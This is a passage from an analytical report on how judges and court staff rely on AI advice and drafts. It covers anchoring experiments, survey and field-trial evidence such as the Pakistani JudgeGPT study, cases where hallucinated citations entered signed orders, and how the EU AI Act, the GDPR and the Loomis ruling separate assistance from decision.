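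When participants could confirm or change the AI's wrong rating, only 25 of the 150 ended up with it, while 58 gave the correct one. The other 67 must have chosen "medium", the only option left. For many people, the wrong advice weakened a correct opinion without replacing it. This effect would not show up in statistics on how often people agree with an AI.

In a second experiment, Agudo and colleagues gave 260 Spanish speakers from several countries nine cases with clearer evidence, and the AI was wrong in three of them. Participants rated guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who had seen the AI's wrong rating first gave an average of 28.2, compared with 18.1 for those who had not seen it. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 70.8 and 79.8, respectively. Wrong advice therefore shifted opinions by about 10 points, even in cases meant to be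 obvious.

Correct advice made much less difference, partly because the evidence in this experiment was so clear that most people were already close to the right answer. Agudo and colleagues conclude that correct advice is less beneficial than it may seem. It might help more in harder cases, as it did in the first experiment.

This pull towards the first number is called anchoring. In other experiments, researchers raised or lowered a risk score, and people's own estimates moved with it. Professional judges are susceptible too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments in which irrelevant numbers influenced the sentences that legal experts chose. They also cite an archival study of mistakes in calculating American sentencing guidelines, which found signs of anchoring.

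Some laboratory results are closer to those from the courts. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), people first predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a program's prediction and could revise their own. They did so in 7% of cases. They knew that the program was right only 68% of the time, information that users of real systems often don't get.

### Following advice when it fits a stereotype

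Average influence can also hide differences between the people being judged. Green and Chen asked 554 Americans recruited online to estimate the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Each participant read 25 short profiles, and a random half also saw a risk score. Green and Chen measured the influence of the score on the estimates for each defendant as

I = (t − c) / (r − c)

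Here c is the average risk estimate from people who don't see the score, t is the average from people who do, and r is the score. If c is 40%, t is 50% and r is 60%, the score's influence is 0.5.

In Green and Chen's study, the score made participants more accurate on average, but they still did worse than the score alone. When the score was higher than participants' unaided estimates, it influenced them 25.9% more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to give an estimate above the score for Black defendants. Decisions based on a score can therefore treat the two groups unequally even when the score itself does not. The participants were not judges, and Green and Chen warn against assuming that judges behave the same way.

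Selective adherence is the tendency to accept advice mainly when it matches a stereotype. Two experiments in the Netherlands, with 1,509 participants in total, tested for it outside criminal law. Participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the experiments found no automation bias. But in the second experiment, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. A later experiment with Dutch civil servants did not find this pattern, so the effect may depend on who decides and how aware they are of discrimination.

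A court could miss selective adherence if it measured only overall agreement. Suppose judges accept 60% of recommendations to detain white defendants and 80% of those to detain Black defendants. If both groups receive the same number of detention recommendations, the overall rate is 70%, which makes judges appear suitably independent of the algorithm.

### Does the public blame judges who override an algorithm?

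Legal scholars have suggested that judges might also follow a score because they can cite it to defend their decisions. If a judge instead releases someone against the recommendation and that person commits a crime, critics can point to the score she ignored.

An experiment with 2,765 American adults tested whether the public assigns blame this way. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others the judge followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Compared with deciding alone, following an algorithm's advice to grant probation increased blame on the judge by 9% of the scale, and rejecting its advice to imprison the driver increased it by 6%. The difference between these two increases was not significant, and neither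 was the difference between human and machine advice.

A second experiment with 1,423 people found that whether the judge followed or rejected the algorithm had no significant effect on how much participants blamed the judge. Participants with the most trust in experts blamed the judge more for rejecting the advice than those with the least trust did. Some participants seemed to see agreement with the algorithm as a failure to exercise judgment, which would explain why following it did not protect the judge from blame.

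These results are evidence against the idea that the public excuses a judge who follows an algorithm. They don't show that judges feel free to override one, because judges may fear bad press that would never come. The scenarios also covered only mistaken releases. People jailed needlessly can't prove that they would have stayed out of trouble, so judges rarely face blame for that mistake, with or without an algorithm.

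### Is there no over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most a modest effect on judges' decisions, and that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. Their March 2026 review is narrative, so they did not search systematically for every relevant study. Nearly all the field evidence comes from the United States.

The Dane County trial in Wisconsin, the decline in Virginia and the resistance in Kentucky strongly support the first conclusion for the scores American courts have used. The evidence for the second is weaker, because an average can't reveal over-reliance. If the PSA had corrected 20 of the judge's decisions in the Dane County trial and led the judge to get 20 others wrong, the overall error rate would have stayed the same. The trial is therefore better evidence against a large net harm in that court than against over-reliance in individual cases.

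In Catalonia, by contrast, officials using RisCanvi, a score for prisoners' risk of reoffending, disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, according to a report cited by Agudo and colleagues. Yet only 18% of the prisoners it labels high-risk go on to reoffend. Nobody knows what the officials would have decided without the score, but agreeing with it is easier because they can confirm the rating with one click, while changing it requires another person's approval.

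Workload may explain some of the variation, since research on automation bias in other fields suggests that it affects how people respond to automated advice. A busy judge may accept a recommendation to save time, or may ignore frequent warnings because she has no time to follow them up. Raji and Liu describe the evidence as mixed. The Dane County trial did not vary the number of cases, so its results are a poor guide to a court where staff have four minutes per file.

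**The design of the study** also affects how often people follow a recommendation. Participants have more reason to resist an AI if they know it is often wrong or have already committed themselves to an answer. In the Spanish experiments, nobody learned the system's error rate. Most of these experiments also used volunteers, who have less experience than judges and nothing at stake. Online participants can't question a defendant or hear from a lawyer, so a score is a larger part of what they know about the case.

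The form of the advice may matter most for newer tools. A risk score is a number without reasons, so a judge who disagrees with it has no argument to answer. Language-model assistants for judges can add reasons, quotations and a proposed result. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations increased agreement even when the answers were wrong. A judge may also adopt an assistant's reasoning without noticing where it came from. No trial like the one in Dane County has tested a score against a reasoned opinion on the same cases, so the modest influence of risk scores is weak evidence that reasoned advice would have little influence.

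### Deciding first and consulting the AI second

If an early recommendation anchors people's decisions, a court could ask its staff to record their own decision before they see the AI's. Some experiments support this. In another study by Green and Chen, cited by Agudo and colleagues, people estimated pretrial risk most accurately when they gave their own estimate first and could revise it after seeing the algorithm's. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) on choosing healthier meals, people who answered first also did better when the AI was wrong, although some still adopted its mistakes.

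The Spanish experiments are less encouraging, because the benefit disappeared once people saw the wrong advice. Agudo and colleagues therefore suggest that the AI should give a second opinion on a human decision, and that a third person should settle disagreements. A court with few staff would often struggle to find that third person.

The procedure also takes time, which these experiments did not measure. In the Los Angeles trial, students took about 5¾ minutes per file without the assistant and 4¼ with it. At that pace, the assistant would save 750 hours a year on 30,000 requests. If staff instead reviewed each file alone and then, to improve accuracy, spent one minute comparing their answers with the assistant's, they would need 500 hours more than without AI.

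It could reduce the reviewing time by having the software show only disagreements. In that trial, students alone were wrong on about 12% of elements and the assistant on about 7%. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 17% of elements, or about 1.2 per file. At 30 seconds each, checking these would add about 300 hours a year. The assistant would be right in roughly two out of three disagreements, so a reviewer who always accepted its answer would make fewer errors than one who never did, and a reviewer who could tell when it was wrong would make fewer still.

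Recording staff's answers before and after they see the AI's also lets a court measure deference, by showing how often staff change their minds and whether the change was an improvement. The court could do this for a random 5% of requests, or 1,500 files. Having staff decide first in those files would take about 60 hours a year more than using the assistant from the start. An independent review of the files could then show how many right answers staff had abandoned after seeing the AI's.

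## What changes when judges research and draft with AI?

When a court shows its staff a recommendation, it can record their answers before and after they see it. This is harder when a judge asks an AI to research a question or draft an order, because nothing she gets back is labelled a recommendation and often nobody else in the court knows she asked.

### What American federal judges report

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 judges from their list of 1,738 active federal judges, and 112 replied in December 2025. Of those who replied, about 62% had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily. The most common tools were Westlaw's research assistant (38%) and ChatGPT (29%). Linna says in Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*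 that, to the team's knowledge, this is the first study of federal judges' AI use based on a random sample.

| Use in the judge's own work | Judges (of 110) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 33 | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 17 | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 8 | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 5 | 4.5% |
| Editing orders, opinions and other filed documents | 3 | 2.7% |
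| Drafting orders, opinions and other filed documents | 2 | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 2 | 1.8% |

Two judges are too few to reliably estimate the share who use AI to make decisions. The true share could plausibly be between 0.2% and 6%, and the questionnaire didn't define "make decisions".

Random sampling stops researchers from picking enthusiasts, but 390 of the chosen judges didn't reply. If none of them had ever used AI at work, the share of users in the whole sample would be 14%. If all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but the published margin of error of nine percentage points covers only chance, not the missing replies. The bias could go either way, since judges who like AI may have been keener to answer, while others may have preferred not to reveal that they use it.

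Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes a National Center for State Courts survey in which every participating judge used generative AI. The participants were early adopters, so their answers can show how judges use these tools but not how many do.

Fifteen judges in the federal survey also said that they did not use AI in their work after reporting that they used one of the listed tools, three of them weekly. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that this was an oversight or that the judges used the tools infrequently. Some judges may also not think of an AI feature inside Westlaw as AI, because it sits next to the ordinary search they have used for decades.

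"Research" is also a broad term. In the debt case, a judge who asks whether a cancelled late fee counts as a payment is doing legal research, and the answer decides the case. She could truthfully tick "legal research" and leave "inform decisions" blank. The judges' comments suggest that this happens. One sometimes proposes using AI in brainstorming sessions to get a first answer to a legal question. Another lets clerks use it for research on the understanding that the judge and clerks still do the reasoning and writing. A third doesn't use AI but has a spouse who does and passes on the findings.

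The result also depends on how researchers group the answers. When Jaitley and colleagues counted preparing questions for a hearing as part of decision-making, the share of judges using AI for decision-making was 10.9%. The 4.5% figure is therefore best read as the share of judges who say they use AI to inform decisions. It probably understates how often AI affects what judges think about a case.

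Judges reported that other people used AI for research in 40% of chambers, but several said they didn't know whether their clerks used it.

### A trial with 1,559 judges in Pakistan

Usage logs record judges' use of AI without relying on what judges remember or admit. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,559 trial judges from 118 district courts in Pakistan, about half of the country's trial judges. All had volunteered for a course at the national judicial academy.

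The researchers built an assistant called JudgeGPT on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. For each question, it searches about 129,000 judgments and statutes by keyword and passes the ten best excerpts to the model. Footnotes in its answers link to the excerpts. The researchers randomly assigned each judge to one of three groups.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work |
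| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

Many judges wanted the tool and the training, so the academy asked for the first group to be this large. Their course had six 90-minute evening lectures with assignments. The judges practised research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check the tool's answers against the sources.

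Targeted training led judges to use the tool much more than generic training did. After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had sent it more than 200 prompts on average, compared with fewer than 50 for those with generic training.

The researchers used a language model to classify 805 judges' prompts to JudgeGPT by what the judges wanted. These are each category's average share of a judge's conversations.

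| What the judge asked for | Share |
|---|---|
| An explanation of the law in general terms | 40% |
| Improvements to a text | 17% |
| A new text | 15% |
| Statutes or judgments on a point | 12% |
| What to decide in a particular case | 8% |
| A summary of a document, or answers about it | 4% |
| Anything else | 5% |

A second classification sorted conversations by how much of the thinking the judge handed over. In 55% of conversations, judges wanted general information. In 17%, they had already settled the substance and wanted the tool to produce or polish the text. In 18%, they delegated the substance by asking the tool to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the opinion with little guidance beyond the facts. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked how the case should be decided. The median judge delegated in 12.5% of conversations,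 so a minority did it much more often.

The 18% figure doesn't measure how often AI decided something, because the classifying model was given only the prompts, and its labels can't show whether a judge adopted the answer. A judge may also have already reached a view and wanted to test it. But the "information" category probably includes questions like the one about the cancelled fee, where a general answer about the law settles a pending case.

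Compared with generic training, targeted training shifted judges' requests towards improving and summarising text and away from open legal questions, which the course had identified as prone to hallucination. It also seemed to encourage judges to make decisions themselves and then use the tool to carry them out. Mehmood and colleagues see this as a move towards safer uses, which is reasonable for the average request.

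Trained judges may still delegate more in total, because they made so many more requests. If they delegated in 18% of 200 prompts, that would be 36 delegated requests in 40 weeks. A judge with generic training who sent 50 prompts would have to delegate 72% of them to match that. A court that trains its judges well should probably expect more risky requests overall, even though they make up a smaller share of the total.

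### How solid is the 6.3%?

The best-known result of the trial is that courts resolved 6.3% more cases. This figure doesn't come from comparing the three groups. Pakistan publishes case numbers by district, not by judge, and the latest figures were for 2024, before the generic-training and control groups started their courses. Mehmood and colleagues therefore compared districts according to the share of their judges who had received JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024. They measured how much each district's output changed from earlier years, after allowing for the national change. Their estimate is

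extra cases per year = 9,239 × *s*

where *s* is the share of the district's judges in that first wave. In the median district *s* was about 0.20, which gives 1,848 extra cases, or 6.3% of the average of about 29,200.

That effect is surprisingly large, given that only a fifth of the judges were in the first wave. If their colleagues' output didn't change, each first-wave judge must have resolved about 32% more cases. In an average district of about 20 judges, each of the four in the first wave would have resolved about 460 extra cases a year, or 38 a month. Yet in the first six months, registered users averaged only about ten conversations a month with JudgeGPT. Ten conversations seem unlikely to free enough time for 38 cases, unless those cases were very simple or the course changed the judges' work in other ways.

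The court records give further reason for caution. Pakistan's trial courts closed 5.0 million cases in 2024, the year of the intervention, up from 3.3 million in 2023. The method removes the average national rise from the estimate, but not differences in how strongly that rise affected particular districts. The paper's summary statistics also list the share of treated judges with a mean of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, although a share can't exceed 1. This may be a mislabelled row, but someone should explain it before a court plans its staffing around the estimate. The researchers also added the court records after registering the trial.

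Two checks support the estimate. It stays positive whichever region is left out, and districts with more treated judges were not already pulling ahead before 2024. The trial provides strong evidence that judges will use such a tool and that training changes how they use it, but much weaker evidence on how many more cases they resolve.

### What appeals and good writing can't show

Faster decisions don't help if more of them are wrong. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases didn't rise in districts with more treated judges, and may have fallen slightly, by less than 1% of the average of 19. Other judges in the same district courts hear these appeals. Mehmood and colleagues could not yet examine appeals to the High Courts or the number of reversals there, which may take years.

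A stable appeal rate is reassuring only if losing parties are as likely as before to challenge a wrong decision. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 decisions are wrong, and losers appeal 10% of the wrong decisions and 1.5% of the right ones. That makes 19.25 appeals on average. Now suppose that with AI, 60 decisions are wrong, but some losers give up because the reasons look polished, so losers appeal only 8% of the wrong decisions. The average falls to 18.9 appeals, although there are 20% more wrong decisions. The appeal rate would also fall if AI helped judges decide more cases and the extra ones were mostly uncontested cases that nobody would appeal.

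The researchers also asked judges to submit opinions from before and after the course, and used GPT-5-mini to compare pairs by the same judge. The model rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. The more cautious of two statistical tests doesn't rule out that this difference arose by chance. Judges also chose which opinions to send in, and 55% of the control group said they used some AI system at least once or twice a week.

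Two Pakistani lawyers checked the model's preferences on 90 pairs of opinions. They agreed with it 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, so the model did about as well as one could expect. But the lawyers and the model saw only the two opinions, so they could judge whether an opinion presented the facts clearly but not whether those facts were in the case file. One American judge in the federal survey had heard of an AI summary of a transcript that included a witness who never testified, and a judgment that relied on that witness could still be clearly written.

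Experienced judges can find serious faults in text that reads well, at least when they know the law and look closely. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Members of the examining committee assessed the results and found "cardinal errors" of law and procedure. They remarked that one answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, are now well behind the best, and newer ones would probably do better. But style is an unreliable measure of correctness whichever model wrote the text, and this problem may get worse if writing improves faster than legal accuracy.

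Researchers could test correctness better by taking a random sample of cases from judges with and without the tool and having other judges decide them again without seeing the original judgments. The researchers could then compare how often the new decisions differ from the originals in each group.

### Deciding before the draft, or from it

In the instructions for classifying JudgeGPT requests, a judge who writes "The defendant is acquitted. Draft the order." has made the decision, while one who supplies only the facts and asks for a judgment has left it to the software. The resulting orders could be identical, so nobody could tell from the text whether the judge or the software had made the decision.

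The order of the steps matters because a person can compare an AI's draft with her own conclusion only if she reached that conclusion first. After finishing a memo, one federal judge's law clerk asked an AI to write one on the same question and found that 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake. If she had asked the AI first, she would have had to check each citation to learn that.

A judge who decides the case before AI drafts the opinion may have settled the result but not the reasons. If she decides that the debt buyer's claim is too late, and the draft explains that a credit can never count as a payment, then by signing it she endorses a much broader rule than she considered. Writing also tests the decision, because judges sometimes find as they write that their reasons don't hold, and they change the result. Software that can produce fluent reasons for either side removes that test. One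 respondent to the federal survey worried that when reviewing employees' work they might miss a nuance they would have caught by doing the work themselves, and expected the risk to be greater with AI.

Judges have worked from their clerks' drafts for generations, so the right comparison for an AI draft is a clerk's draft, rather than the work of a judge who writes every word alone. But a clerk has usually read the file and can tell the judge which point was difficult. An AI draft may be worded as confidently on its weakest points as on its strongest. Another survey respondent suggested using AI to propose different legal conclusions after chambers has reached its own. The judge would still make the comparison, and could then test it against the AI's proposals.

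The Pakistani trial varied judges' access to AI and their training, but not whether they decided before seeing a draft, so it doesn't show how much that order matters. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, whose review mainly covers risk scores, found substantial gaps in research on how judges respond to AI advice. The anchoring experiments suggest that reading a draft first would pull a judge's decision towards it, but they mostly used numbers, not reasoned opinions.

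In a direct experiment, researchers would give judges the same files with drafts that are sometimes wrong. A randomly chosen half of the judges would record their decision and main reason before opening the draft. The researchers would count the wrong drafts each half signed, then ask the judges to explain, without looking at the text, why the losing side had lost. This last step would identify judges who reached the right result but couldn't defend it.

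### How AI errors got into signed orders

In two American cases from 2025, a draft became a court order before anyone had properly read it. The judges explained what had happened in letters to Senator Charles Grassley, who published them that October.

In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. A defence lawyer then wrote to the court that the opinion misstated the outcomes of cases and contained quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited. Neals withdrew the opinion. He told Senator Grassley that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, without permission and against his chambers' policy, and that the draft had gone out before the usual review. He has since put his AI policy in writing.

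In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. The state's lawyers pointed out that his order named parties who were not in the case and quoted words that were not in the law. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version that still blocked the law. He wrote in a letter that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help with the draft, and that the court had published an early version by mistake. He now requires a second person to review each draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached.

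In both cases the losing side's lawyers found the errors, because they had a strong reason to read closely. Similarly, a federal judge in the survey, who has had between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time, said they were unlikely to spot invented cases in lawyers' briefs unless the opponent reported them.

Both judges said their drafts had skipped the normal review. If so, these cases are weak evidence of whether that review would have caught the mistakes. A ban on AI is not enough on its own, since Neals already had one. Of the judges in the survey, 20% formally prohibited AI in their chambers. In the New Jersey case, the intern's research ended up as the court's reasoning, so calling a use of AI "research" does little to guarantee that it stays out of the decision.

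Errors can also enter through a draft that one of the parties supplies, because American trial judges often ask the winning side to prepare the order. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case in Georgia, the trial judge ruled against the wife in an order that relied partly on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently prepared the order. The wife had to appeal, and in June 2025 the state's court of appeals set the order aside and fined the lawyer. The appeal judges suspected that AI had invented the cases.

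In October 2025 an appeal court in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, went further and annulled a conviction because of how the judge had written the judgment. It ordered a new trial before a different judge. The judgment still contained a chatbot's offer of a revised section ready to copy and paste. This proved that AI had written some of the text, but not whether the judge had decided to convict before using it. If he had kept a dated note of his decision and reasons from before he used the chatbot, the appeal court would have had something to check.

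### When the software always drafts first

Arbitration is a private alternative to court, in which the parties agree to let an arbitrator make a binding decision, called an award. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. The system summarises each side's claims and lets the parties correct the summary. It then analyses the documents and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, can change it, and issues the award.

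Letting the parties correct the summary is a safeguard, because they know the file better than anyone and can repair an omission before the system reasons from it. In the flight case, the passenger would probably have noticed that the reserve crew was missing from the summary. The arbitrator then always works from a draft. American courts seldom overturn an award for a mistake of law or fact, so the arbitrator's review of that draft is usually the last chance to catch one.

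It is hard to judge the arbitrators' review by how often they change the draft. Suppose 10 of 100 drafts reach the wrong result and arbitrators change the result in 10. They may have corrected all 10 errors, or missed them all and changed 10 correct results. Changes to the wording are even less informative, since an arbitrator can improve every paragraph without questioning the result. To find out whether the review works, the association could have a second arbitrator decide a random sample of the files without seeing the draft.

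## Where do laws and court rules separate assistance from decision?

The same tool can count as assistance under one rule and as a decision under another, because the rules apply different tests. The EU's AI Act classifies systems by the task their makers intend them for, and drafting an arbitration award is a high-risk task whoever signs it. A human arbitrator reviews every award that the American Arbitration Association's software drafts, but in the EU that review wouldn't change the software's classification. Other rules depend on what a person does with the output, or on how strongly the output influences the result.

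### Software for courts under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's list of high-risk AI systems includes those meant to help a judicial authority, usually a court, research and interpret the facts and the law, and apply the law to a particular case. The list also covers similar uses in arbitration and other alternatives to court. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight.

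These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. For AI systems used in courts, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market.

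The fullest explanation of the entry is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published it for consultation in May, and courts may disagree with it. The entry joins research and application with "and", but the Commission reads this as "or", so the entry covers a system that helps with either task. Applying the law includes subsumption (deciding whether the facts satisfy a legal rule), even for a single element of the rule. An assistant like the one in Los Angeles would therefore be high-risk in a European court, even if it didn't recommend a result.

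The entry covers tools that interpret the statutes and judgments they find, resolve an ambiguity or draw a legal conclusion, but not tools that only retrieve those sources.

A system inside the entry can still escape the high-risk label if it does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicates;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
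- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

The system's maker decides whether an exemption applies. Risk scores for defendants never qualify, because the exemptions exclude systems that profile people. A recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles of an EU law) also excludes purely ancillary administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments before publication.

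Applied to the six stages, the Commission's examples divide court tools roughly as follows.

| Stage | Outside the entry or exempt | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for law | Searching by keyword or area of law | Choosing precedents by analysing the facts of the case |
| 2. Triage | Sorting claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Advising whether a claim is admissible |
| 3. Extraction and summary | Listing the parties; building a chronology from the evidence | Possibly, selecting the key arguments from a transcript |
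| 4. Classification | No example | Applying the law to the facts, even for one element |
| 5. Recommendation or prediction | Comparing finished decisions with past ones | Suggesting a result in a pending case |
| 6. Drafting | Polishing a judgment that the judge wrote | Drafting the reasons or the decision |

One example is close to the German projects for mass claims. Software that only extracts facts and groups similar cases could be exempt as preparation. If it also finds earlier decisions and suggests text modules, the whole system is high-risk, because the Commission assesses linked parts together. On this reading, OLGA, which groups diesel appeals, might be exempt, while Frauke, which offers passages for judgments, would probably not be. In the earlier example, however, the passenger's claim went wrong during grouping, before anyone chose a text module.

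The exemptions exist because these kinds of tools typically don't materially influence a decision. But a maker whose tool meets one of the four conditions doesn't have to show that this is true of its own product. The test is the task the tool performs, which is practical because a company can classify its product before selling it, when nobody knows yet how judges will use it.

The test can miss influence at the early stages. The Commission's draft also seems inconsistent on this point. It treats scoring or ranking material as more than a narrow procedural task, but exempts a case-law database that answers searches in ordinary language and summarises the results. Such a search normally has to rank what it finds, and the ranking can keep a whole line of cases out of the summary.

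### Human review under the AI Act

A maker can't avoid the high-risk label by requiring a person to approve each output. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the task is narrow, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. This gives courts a reason to have the judge decide first. For instance, a tool that compares a judge's own draft with the file and lists facts she hasn't addressed can be exempt, as long as it doesn't suggest how to resolve them.

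Article 14 requires makers of systems that remain high-risk to design them so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, override its output and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Awareness is a modest goal, given the experiments in which warnings changed what people knew more than what they did. A stricter reading would require makers to show that reviewers catch a reasonable share of planted errors, but the article doesn't specify what share they should catch.

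The entry covers courts, not the ordinary work of law firms. Lawyers act for their clients rather than for a judicial authority, so even a tool that writes a whole brief falls outside it. The same software could be high-risk when a judge uses it but not when a lawyer does. This makes sense in a contested case, where an opponent and a judge will test the brief. But in a default case, the debt buyer's lawyer might use AI to prepare the complaint, and only a busy clerk would check it.

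### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Read literally, the rule would be easy to avoid, because an official who clicks "approve" has added a human step.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, closed part of that gap in its SCHUFA ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

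The CJEU held that calculating the score can be the automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise OQ couldn't get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the lender wouldn't know how the score worked. Article 22 then forbids such scoring unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

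The case leaves open how to prove that people draw strongly on a score. The judges didn't measure this themselves but relied, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, on the German court's description that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

Suppose software screens 1,000 applications for a public benefit and flags 100 as doubtful. Officials refuse 95 of the flagged applications, and 300 of the other 900 for reasons that the software doesn't check. The figure that matters under SCHUFA is the 95% refusal rate for flagged applications. The overall agreement rate, 695 cases out of 1,000, makes officials look more independent than they are when the software flags an application.

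Even 95% doesn't prove that the flag caused the refusals. If other officials reviewed the same 100 files without the flag and refused 93, the flag would have made little difference. If they refused 40, it would have decided most of the cases. An agency could test this by hiding the flag from officials in a random sample of files. Without such a test, it would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as how long officials spend on a flagged file, whether they open the documents, and whether disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing, as it does for the Catalan officials who use RisCanvi.

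It isn't clear how far the ruling applies to courts. Separate EU rules govern personal data in criminal cases. In civil cases, a court that buys scores from a company is in much the same position as the bank. A court that runs its own assistant may be able to explain the output, which would narrow the gap that worried the CJEU. A court could also draw strongly on an output outside stage 5, since a page selection or a label on one element could determine a result, but the ruling doesn't decide that point.

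### A score that may count but not decide

In the best-known American ruling, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the line between assistance and decision depends on the reasons a judge gives. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to trying to flee a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car during a shooting, which he denied. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him high-risk on all three scales.

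The trial judge refused probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. He imposed consecutive sentences of four and seven years, with six of those years in confinement. Loomis argued that using the risk score was unfair, partly because its maker kept the method secret and partly because the score relied on data about groups.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS. Judges can't use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They may use it to help assess whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but it can't be the deciding factor. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

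Every report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, including that the maker keeps the weights secret, that the score identifies high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies suggest it may rate too many minority offenders as high-risk.

These limits are hard to apply. If a judge concludes that an offender can't live safely in the community, prison usually follows, so a score that may inform the judgment about safety will also affect whether the offender goes to prison. In ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin similarly said that a high score will in practice make a minimum sentence much less likely.

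The trial judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may have been right, but he couldn't know. Reasons independent of the score show that he could have imposed that sentence without it, but not that he would have. If a crime and a criminal record could justify four years or six equally well, the score may have led the judge to choose one over the other.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* that judges should meaningfully explain their reasoning about the tool on the record. This would help an appeal court find a judge who misunderstood the score, but not one who was anchored by it. To measure anchoring, researchers need a comparison like the one in Dane County, and even that can't show whether the score anchored the judge in a single case.

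### What judges may do with AI

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists summarising text as a potentially useful task. It recommends against using AI for legal analysis, or to find new information that the judge can't verify independently. Judges must always read the underlying documents and are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name. They generally don't have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment.

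This is almost the reverse of the AI Act's order. Under the Act, ordinary legal search is not high-risk, but a summary that selects the key arguments may be. The English guidance is mostly about what chatbots get wrong, whereas the Act is about which tasks affect a case. Advice based on reliability can go out of date quickly. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary wrote in October 2025 that public chatbots don't produce convincing legal analysis. That is hard to defend as a general statement after the German exam results and Posner and Saran's experiments, though there may be other reasons to leave analysis to the judge.

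In interim guidance issued in July 2025, the US federal judiciary's administrative office warned against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It advised judges and staff to verify what AI produces and consider whether to disclose its use. Individual courts set their own policies, and the survey of federal judges showed that some ban AI in chambers and others allow it. Canada's Federal Court promised in 2023 not to use AI in making its judgments without first consulting the public.

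None of these rules defines where research ends and deciding begins. A judge who asks an AI whether a cancelled late fee counts as a payment could be going against the English advice on research but complying with the American guidance if she makes the final ruling herself. She might also consider neither because she sees the question as routine.

### What lawyers must check and declare

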